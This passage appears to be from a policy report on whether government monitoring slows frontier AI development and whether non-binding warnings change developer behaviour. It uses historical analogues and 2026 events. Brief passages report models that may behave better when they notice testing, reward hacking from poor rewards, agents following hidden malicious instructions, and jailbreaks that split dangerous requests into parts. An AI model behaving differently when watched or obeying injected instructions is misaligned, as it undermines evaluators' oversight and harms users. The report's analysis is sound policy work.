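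The secrecy orders are more relevant because they affected companies. The large firms among them look most like today's developers, and their fall in patenting could not be distinguished from chance. The estimate for 1946–1950 was a fall of 22 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 48 points to a rise of about 5. The orders may therefore have had a substantial effect that the data were too imprecise to confirm.

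Diversification protected firms, as size did. Firms whose wartime applications had all become secret were less likely to patent at all in 1946–1950, by about 61 percentage points if they had worked in a single field before the war and 32 points if they were more diversified. Google and Meta could move staff and money to other businesses if restrictions made AI research less attractive. OpenAI and Anthropic are rich but depend almost entirely on AI, so they would have more to lose and more reason to resist. The comparison is rough, because most of the single-field firms were probably also small.

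Even a rich developer that can easily pay for guards and clerks might have to wait nine months for a new researcher's clearance. At the rate AISI estimated in 2026, frontier capabilities would grow almost fivefold in that time. A regime that required clearances for everyone who trained or tested the most capable models could therefore burden developers far more than one would expect from its budget. Quick review of documents that companies already had would burden them much less.

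The voluntary cryptography scheme is the closest match to AI monitoring in form, and the Xerox case is the closest in incentives. Like Xerox, frontier AI developers want government contracts and goodwill, so officials may be able to influence what they publish without any legal power. Developers would most likely shift some research into secrecy, so a count of papers would exaggerate the fall in research.

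The studies of individuals are also relevant to regimes that watch people as well as companies, as governments would if they tracked and interviewed leading AI researchers, which Barnett suggests. Many of these researchers were born outside the United States, including a good number in China. If interviews seemed to threaten their jobs or freedom, they might respond as researchers did to the China Initiative. Those who left might keep working on AI, but the government could no longer monitor their work, and a rival country might gain it. University researchers and volunteers on open projects would be similarly exposed because they lack a large employer to pay for lawyers and fines.

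There are also far fewer frontier developers than scientists. Jia and colleagues could detect a 2% change because they had records for more than 110,000 people, whose individual variations largely cancelled out. Among five to ten companies, a single failed training run or change of chief executive could easily hide an effect of that size.

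## Has monitoring slowed or shifted AI development?

By December 2026, AISI had been testing frontier models for three years, the EU's duties had applied for sixteen months, and California's had applied for eleven. If monitoring on this scale affects research, some signs should be visible by now. Critics have predicted several effects, but each could also have another cause.

| Possible effect | What we would expect to see | What else could cause it |
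|---|---|---|
| Less research | Slower growth in capabilities | Shortage of chips or money |
| Caution about release | Fewer or later releases, especially where rules are strict | Privacy law, commercial strategy |
| Avoidance of thresholds | Many models just under a legal limit | More efficient training |
| Relocation | Staff and training runs moving abroad | Cheaper power, better pay |
| Retreat from the market | Longer internal use before release | Fear of misuse |
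| Fear of keeping records | Fewer safety tests on file | Secrecy towards rivals |

Slower growth in capabilities would suggest that developers were doing less research. The other signs would mostly suggest that they were redirecting their research, which could leave the pace of progress unchanged.

### No visible slowdown

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One of these, o1-mini, scored about 137. At 14 points a year from there, the best score would have reached 167 by November 2026. That month Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, about half a year ahead of that pace.

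Pretraining loss shows a similar pattern. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

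OpenAI's models began improving seven times faster a month after California's reporting law took effect. The law is not a plausible cause of the speedup, and the figures are nearly as weak as evidence on whether it slowed the models' progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, attributes the change to OpenAI solving a pretraining problem in early 2026. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and it then applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's figures fit this account. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss of Anthropic's released models fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.042 in the next 21 months, so the pace rose by only about a third. The two companies measure loss on different text, but a cause common to the whole industry should probably have had a larger effect at Anthropic.

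Loss also misses much of what developers do. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored about 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A developer could therefore slow down in pretraining and make up for it later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that improvement on capability measures did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as improvement in OpenAI's loss.

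### Why the trend cannot clear monitoring

Companies were also spending more on chips, and their researchers were getting more help from AI. These changes could hide a moderate loss of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how they combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a company doubles both its labour (including work by AI) and its research compute in a year, and its progress doubles as a result. If monitoring then takes up a tenth of the labour, progress rises by 89% instead of 100%. An outsider would see much faster progress than the year before and would have no reason to suspect a loss. The company could make up the loss with about 14% more compute.

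Monitoring's effect is hard to isolate because experts disagree about the size of these other causes. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would have bought more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Any estimate of monitoring's effect would have to come from what remained after accounting for both AI and compute, and the effect is probably smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

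The index can still rule out a very large slowdown. Suppose it stood at 155 at the start of 2026, roughly on the trend line. It then rose 19 points in a little over ten months, or 22 points a year. If monitoring had halved the pace, the index would have risen 44 points a year without it, more than three times the trend, which is hard to believe. But monitoring could easily have slowed the pace by 5% or 10% without a detectable change in the index.

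Whether AI development appears to have slowed also depends on the measure used. Progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. It did not accelerate on the fourth, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Someone who used only that test might blame regulators for the lack of acceleration, although companies had not trained their models for those conditions.

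### Releases and relocation

Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its image-capable Llama models in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both disputes were mainly about personal data and came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They show that European rules can delay a product, but they are not evidence about the effects of monitoring.

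A better test would compare the delay between American and European launches before and after August 2025, separately for models trained with more and less than 10²⁵ operations. If the delay grew only for the larger models, whose developers have extra duties, monitoring would be a plausible cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Anthropic has not released models less often. The company's loss chart includes four models released in the year to February 2025 and five in the seven months from April 2026. The 2026 count is slightly generous, because Anthropic offered the first of the five, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that US limits on releases could slow innovation, but those limits were compulsory, so any harm they did would result from compulsion.

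There is no good evidence that monitoring has driven frontier research abroad. Leaving Europe would do little to help a developer avoid the AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells a model there, wherever the company is based. Work could still shift towards China if American companies slowed down, and that should shrink the American lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months for most models. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too and leave the gap about the same.

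### Have developers kept models under the thresholds?

Economists have a well-tested way to detect firms that stay small to avoid a rule. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France has more firms with 49 employees and fewer with 50 than expected. To measure the excess, economists fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from 50 and compare it with the actual numbers near 50.

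In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but that the share that patented dipped just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms tended to patent more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. If a successful invention had made them grow, they would have taken on the extra duties. Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5% to 6%. The loss was mostly in small improvements, with little sign of harm to radical inventions.

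The French rules require firms to do things such as consult staff committees and share profits, which costs far more than filing a report. The 5–6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of monitoring AI. But the study does show that a threshold can discourage innovation even among firms that the rule does not cover.

A threshold based on training compute would have a different effect, because an AI developer that finds a more efficient method moves further below it, while a French firm that innovates moves closer to its limit. The compute threshold would therefore encourage research on efficiency, which would make AI harder to monitor. California's second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, works more like the French one, because a successful product pushes a company over it.

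CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database contained three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All three of the largest came out in 2025, before California's law took effect. The lack of newer models that size could mean that developers were avoiding the law, or the database may be missing them, since developers had largely stopped disclosing their training compute.

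In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Many had used much less, so the models do not appear to cluster just below the threshold. McCandlish credited better algorithms. Anthropic has also asked legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The company would have little reason to ask for that if it were shrinking its models to avoid the law.

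His statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" models could exclude the largest, such as Mythos and Fable. Nesov had earlier estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10²⁶ operations, but now thought the figure might be a quarter of that. Errors this large make clustering almost impossible to detect from outside, because a model just under the limit could appear to be far above it.

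Even perfect data might cover too few models to show whether developers are staying just below the limit. Suppose the fifteen models in Epoch AI's middle group were spread evenly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale. One or two would fall within 20% of the upper limit by chance. Four would look suspicious, but four or more would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The French economists, by comparison, had data on tens of thousands of firms.

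Compliance is also likely to cost too little to cause much clustering just below the threshold at the frontier. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered large models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. If reporting on such a model cost $1 million, a developer that stayed below the threshold would risk a worse product to save at most 1% of its training budget. Clustering is more likely among smaller companies, which are less able to spread the cost, or under rules that require much more than reports.

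Developers might also respond to a threshold by changing their methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposes, they would train smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As preliminary evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through similar later training. The model with the weakest base scored 3.19 on an automated measure of misbehaviour, and the one with the strongest scored 2.67. But the model with the strongest base was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may only have behaved better under observation.

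Kaplan describes a limit, which is stronger than monitoring, but a loss figure that triggered extra reporting could have a similar, weaker effect. A developer would lose almost nothing by making its pretraining loss look worse, because customers never see it. Total training compute is harder to manipulate this way, since California's law also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

### Internal use and safety records

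The best models inside AI companies are ahead of those on sale. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan published scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, one from September 2026 scored 181.8, while Fable 5.2, which went on sale in November, scored 179.4. By then Anthropic was using a model internally that scored 186.3.

Long delays between training a model and releasing it are what we would expect if monitoring made companies reluctant to release models, but they also occurred before monitoring began. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, before any government had begun regular tests of frontier models. To link these delays to monitoring, researchers would need to know when several companies first used each of their models internally, including models from before 2023.

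There is even less evidence on whether companies are avoiding safety tests. In a 2025 index cited by CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as cyberterrorism or biological weapons. The American laws had not yet taken effect, so a later edition could show whether the number had changed. But it would cover only published tests, and a company could publish more to satisfy the law while running fewer tests whose results might embarrass it.

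Companies have other reasons for secrecy. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It would be hard to tell this motive from fear of regulators by counting published records.

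### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest recent slowdown at a frontier developer was voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

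Delaying Anthropic's training run until January may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use anything the researchers have learned since November.

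The same forecasters expect a larger effect if companies wait before using each new model in their research. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that a law might start with 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

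These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers continue to observe the wait as AI takes over more of the research. If they are roughly right, the length of a delay matters less than which step it holds up. A six-week wait for an official to answer questions about a planned training run might slow progress very little, while a two-week delay to the internal use of every new model could slow it much more. A reporting duty that let the work continue would avoid both delays.

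Anthropic set the terms of its own delay, so, like OpenAI's pause, it is weak evidence about regulation. Amodei also hoped that rivals would follow the company's example, a benefit that a company obeying an order would not get. Outside evaluators had recently begun work inside Anthropic, so monitoring may have influenced the decision, but Amodei did not give that as a reason. Alongside the delay, Anthropic was moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, as Roger Dearnaley noted in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Governments would probably welcome that shift, and it could slow the company's progress more than the delay itself.

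### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would need some developers, or parts of them, to come under monitoring earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their research. Existing laws do not create this difference in timing. New York's law will cover almost the same companies as California's, and most of them already have duties under European law and take part in voluntary tests.

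A lower compute threshold would create a better comparison. If California lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the law would cover models between the two for the first time. Larger models would already be covered, and smaller ones would remain exempt. Researchers could then see whether developers changed the size or release date of the newly covered models more than those of the others. They would need plans that companies had recorded before anyone proposed the change, because AI companies might react early. American stem-cell research, for example, fell before President Bush announced his funding rules.

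Even so, there might be only fifteen or so such models. An experiment inside the companies would provide more data. Suppose five developers each had 20 research teams, and a lottery chose half of the teams to start reporting to a government body in January 2027 and the rest a year later. During that year, researchers would compare the two groups on:

- the compute each team needed to reach a fixed score on an unfamiliar test;
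- the experiments it proposed, ran and abandoned;
- the planned and actual size of its training runs;
- the dates on which it finished a model, first used it internally and released it in each region;
- the safety tests it planned, ran and wrote up;
- the people who left, and where they went.

If changes in output normally varied between teams with a standard deviation of 20%, an experiment with 100 teams would have a good chance of detecting an 11% fall. An experiment with ten companies, five in each group, could reliably detect only a fall of more than a third. Neither experiment could detect an effect as small as the 2% drop in papers among American scientists with Chinese co-authors.

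Teams in the same company can pass work to one another. If a monitored team gave its most sensitive project to an unmonitored one, the first team's output would fall and the second's would rise, but the company might have lost nothing. The researchers would therefore have to track projects as well as teams. They would also need to compare each company's total output with its own forecast from before the lottery, in case monitoring half the teams made everyone more cautious.

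Safety tests would need to be studied separately, because a team that feared what its records might reveal could stop planning tests as well as running them. Independent testers could examine models from both groups and compare how many dangers each group had missed.

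## Do warnings without legal force change what developers do?

Monitoring could make AI safer without changing the pace of research, as long as someone acted on the findings. The effect of a warning depends on who receives it and what they lose by ignoring it. Researchers have studied these effects for decades in aviation, medicine and pollution control. There is very little data for AI, though a series of warnings about encryption in December 2026 gives some idea of how developers respond.

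### Ways to signal risk without a licence

A government's simplest option is to publish a test result and let others react. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI did not ask OpenAI to do anything, but a customer could cite the report when asking for better safeguards. Most customers can't interpret a raw result, so an agency may turn it into a hazard grade, such as a letter or a number of stars.

Companies will work to improve a grade, but this may not reduce the danger. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho and colleagues (2019) used better data and could not confirm the fall in illness. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and illness later fell similarly in neighbouring counties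 that had not changed their grading.

In an advisory, an agency recommends an action, such as users keeping an AI agent away from their passwords or hospitals installing a particular update. Requiring a reply to a recommendation adds some pressure, because the recipient can refuse but has to explain why.

Purchasing rules and liability add a financial incentive. A government can refuse to buy AI systems that lack certain safeguards, while companies remain free to sell them to others. Such rules have the most influence on companies that want government contracts.

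In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Developers would have to pay for harm caused by a certified system only if they had been negligent, but for harm caused by an uncertified system even if they were not at fault.

Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Without a certificate, its maker would expect to pay $1 million a year. With one, it would expect to pay $250,000 if victims could prove negligence in only a quarter of cases. The company will therefore probably seek a certificate if it costs less than the $750,000 a year it saves. The incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

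### Recommendations that need an answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles. It cannot make rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. After an investigation, it sends recommendations to named organisations, such as a manufacturer, an airline or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to reply in writing to any recommendation it receives, stating whether it will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and explaining any refusal. The NTSB then grades the response and publishes the grade.

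The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued about 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80% of them. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its advice, but it probably overstates the NTSB's influence. The board grades the responses itself, and it may avoid recommendations that it expects recipients to refuse. Some recipients would have made the change after a fatal crash even without a recommendation.

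Regulators and industry can also take many years to accept a recommendation. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended reducing flammable vapour in fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008. Railways took even longer to adopt automatic systems that stop a train before a collision. The NTSB began recommending them after a fatal crash in 1969. Congress required them in 2008, after another crash killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

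In both cases, the expensive change came only when someone made it compulsory. Much of the NTSB's success comes from persuading the FAA, which can require airlines and manufacturers to act. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so CAISI would have to persuade the developers themselves.

### What drug warnings did to prescribing

A boxed warning is the most serious kind on an American drug label. The manufacturer has to print it, but doctors may still prescribe the drug, so for them it is only advice.

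*Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of warnings from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 16 drugs or drug classes. Some warnings had large and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors often prescribed less of the drug instead, and any increase in monitoring was small and brief. Warnings also reduced new patients' use of a drug more than existing patients' use. If AI developers respond in the same way, a warning may affect which models they build next more than it affects models already in use.

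*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* notes that doctors who stop prescribing a drug after a boxed warning may switch to another. The switch helps patients only if the alternative is safer.

The FDA's warnings about antidepressants had effects well beyond the patients they concerned. Trials had shown that about 4% of children and adolescents taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. The FDA began issuing warnings in 2003 and required a boxed warning in 2004. Lu and colleagues (2014) used the records of about 7.5 million people in 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with projections of the earlier trends.

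| Age group | Antidepressant use, second year after the warnings | Poisonings by psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 31% below trend | 22% above trend |
| 18–29 | 24% below trend | 34% above trend |
| 30–64 | 15% below trend | No clear rise |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the warnings, together with heavy news coverage, may have led to more suicide attempts by leaving depressed young people untreated. Critics objected to using poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts, since some poisonings are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. Other national data on self-harm showed no similar rise, and Lu and colleagues found no increase in deaths by suicide. The fall in prescriptions is much less disputed. Prescriptions also fell among people over 30, whom the FDA had not warned about, so a narrow warning can discourage use among people it doesn't concern.

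Other research shows that people can easily credit a warning with a change that was already under way. According to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, prescriptions for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone peaked in May 2007, when a widely reported analysis linked it to heart attacks. They had already fallen substantially by October, a month before the Canadian government issued its warning. The fall continued, but the study could not establish whether the warning had added to it. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, says that simple before-and-after comparisons ignore such trends and may overstate a warning's effect.

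### Publishing factories' pollution

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. American factories have to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures, but the law that created the inventory does not require factories to release less.

The inventory is a closer parallel to AI monitoring than drug warnings are, because its figures can embarrass the companies that cause the risk. In 1988, as the first reports came due, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government published the figures in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies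 with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of the fall was due to other causes, including a major clean air law in 1990, and some may not have been real. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air. A company that reports its own figures can improve them by changing how it calculates them. AI developers could do the same with safety scores unless someone else ran some of the tests.

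### What the successful warnings had in common

Two British warnings about antipsychotic drugs, issued in 2004 and 2009, allow an unusually direct comparison. The drugs increase the risk of stroke and death in people with dementia. Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, studied how 87 Scottish medical practices responded. The 2004 warning went directly to every prescriber and asked them to review all patients taking the drugs. The share of dementia patients taking an antipsychotic had been rising for years, but it immediately fell by 5.9 percentage points. The 2009 warning appeared in a bulletin with a limited readership and mainly advised doctors not to start new patients on the drugs. It had no immediate effect, although the share fell gradually from 18.4% to 13.5% over two years.

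A warning seems to work faster when it goes to a named person or organisation and asks for a specific action. A public reply also helps, because others can check whether the recipient did what it promised. NTSB recommendations to the FAA have all three features. The 2004 drug warning had no public reply, and the pollution inventory did not ask for any particular action, so a warning can succeed without having all three.

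An AI testing body could use this approach without licensing anything. Suppose testers found that a model's safeguards failed whenever a user split a dangerous request into small parts. They could recommend that the developer check whole conversations, and they could ask it for a written answer. The developer could refuse and release the model anyway, but it would have to publish its reasons.

The NTSB's 90-day deadline for replies would be too long for AI developers, because capabilities would grow by about two-thirds in that time at the rate AISI estimated in 2026. Two weeks might be enough for a company that already had the test results. If the details would help attackers, the testers could keep them secret and publish only the date of the recommendation and whether the developer had accepted it.

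Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an acceptance rate like the NTSB's, so outsiders can't tell how often developers follow their advice.

### When most warnings are false alarms

Even good tests produce many false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose a body reviews 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. If it detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, it will flag 135 models, 95 of which are safe.

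| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct. A developer that receives several false alarms might start ignoring all warnings.

Acting on such a warning can still be right if precautions are cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would fully prevent the harm. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, a warning with a roughly 30% chance of being right justifies spending up to about $296 million. Acting on all 135 warnings would cost $1.35 billion and prevent $40 billion of harm. If the possible harm were only $20 million, the expected benefit would be about $6 million, less than the precaution costs, so it would be better to ignore the warning.

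In this example, a precaution is worth taking after a warning if the possible harm exceeds about $34 million. Above $865 million, it is worth taking even without a warning, because about 1.2% of models that receive no warning are also dangerous. Warnings are therefore useful only when the possible harm is between these two figures.

The developer may choose differently if other people would suffer most of the harm. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, the precaution would save it money only when the total harm exceeded about $338 million. If the total were between about $34 million and $338 million, society would gain from the precaution but the developer would lose. Heavier liability could remove this conflict by making the developer pay for more of the harm, but a more accurate test would not.

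A second test can reduce false alarms. If the testers re-examined all 135 flagged models with an equally accurate and fully independent test, they would expect to flag 32 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones. About 77% of the warnings would then be correct, but 18 of the 50 dangerous models would get no warning, compared with 10 after a single test. An agency could give private warnings to developers of models flagged once and public warnings only about models flagged twice. A second test would help much less if it shared a weakness with the first, for example if the model recognised both as tests.

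Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. The FDA warned that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, might cause serious psychiatric problems, and it required a boxed warning in 2009. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* reports that varenicline use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 a trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in psychiatric problems, and the FDA removed the boxed warning. Some people who avoided the drug may have kept smoking, which is far more dangerous. Similarly, a false warning about an AI model that finds software flaws could stop defenders from using it.

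### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published warnings about Chinese models whose developers it does not regulate. On 30 September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%.

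There is no good evidence on whether this warning reduced use of DeepSeek's models. NIST reports that downloads of the models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before CAISI published its results. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, and some downloaded models are never run.

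Researchers could compare weekly downloads of DeepSeek's models with those of other Chinese models that CAISI had not tested, although DeepSeek's release of a new experimental model the day before the warning would complicate the comparison. If DeepSeek's downloads fell relative to the others, users might have switched to a Chinese model with the same weaknesses. To find out whether DeepSeek had changed its behaviour, CAISI could repeat the hijacking test on later DeepSeek models and on comparable models from companies it had not criticised.

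The warning also lacked most of the features that seem to have helped elsewhere. CAISI described risks to software developers, consumers and national security, but its published summary did not ask DeepSeek for a reply or recommend a specific precaution, such as denying DeepSeek agents access to passwords or email. The agency also mixed its security findings with claims about American leadership. In the same announcement, the US Commerce Secretary said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Even if the test results are accurate, a buyer in another country might reasonably wonder whether CAISI was warning about a danger or promoting American products.

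### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Anthropic had published some of its models' cryptographic discoveries. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature method, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither discovery affected systems in use.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

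On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption and told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods. The agency also suggested longer keys as a stopgap for equipment that operators could not yet upgrade.

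The timing made the advice confusing, because the agencies seemed to be recommending the standards that Anthropic had just questioned. On 3 December a British official said that the new discovery was valid, concerned other algorithms and was unrelated to Anthropic's paper. He had learned of it through classified channels and would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some people online feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on 5 December, still withholding their methods.

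Large companies responded quickly. On the night of the NSA's advisory, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and five others urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible", in a statement that Tsai quotes. Google and Mozilla announced they would speed up their own changes. But Google had already planned to finish its changes by 2029, and Otto reports that new national security systems would have to use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January under an existing purchasing rule. As with rosiglitazone, the change was under way before the warning. The first companies to respond were also unusually well informed, since Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries and Cloudflare had received a briefing. A small hospital with old equipment might respond much more slowly.

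Officials may have influenced research as well as defence. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. Citing a Reuters report, Wheatley (2026) writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Anthropic paused in October and that OpenAI and Google followed in November. But he dates the government's instruction to just before the NSA's advisory, which would be after the pauses it supposedly caused. He calls the instruction both a request and an order, and doesn't identify a law that required the companies to comply. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause.

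If the reports are right, this is the clearest case so far of frontier developers stopping research because officials asked them to. But it would be weak evidence of how developers respond to ordinary warnings, because these companies had made the discoveries themselves and already took the danger seriously. They may also have worried about what officials would do if they refused. Breaking encryption brings in little revenue, so pausing that work would cost a developer much less than delaying its next commercial model.

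A pause could also harm defenders. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives people time to respond. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards could slow legitimate research if they block work that resembles preparation for an attack. Wheatley reports that some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If they are right, a two-month pause could use up most of the American lead in this field.

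The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for researchers doing this work, according to the Reuters report. Such a requirement would move the government from warning researchers to licensing them. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) describes the restrictions as still under consideration.

Company records could show how much the government's request mattered. An independent reviewer could compare the date of each request with each company's weekly use of compute for cryptography and for other mathematics. If compute use for cryptography fell sharply just after a request while other mathematics continued, the request would be a likely cause. If it had fallen earlier, the companies had probably decided on their own to cut back. The reviewer would also need to check whether the researchers had stopped the work or continued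 it under another name.

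## Does a voluntary regime stay voluntary? The United States in 2026

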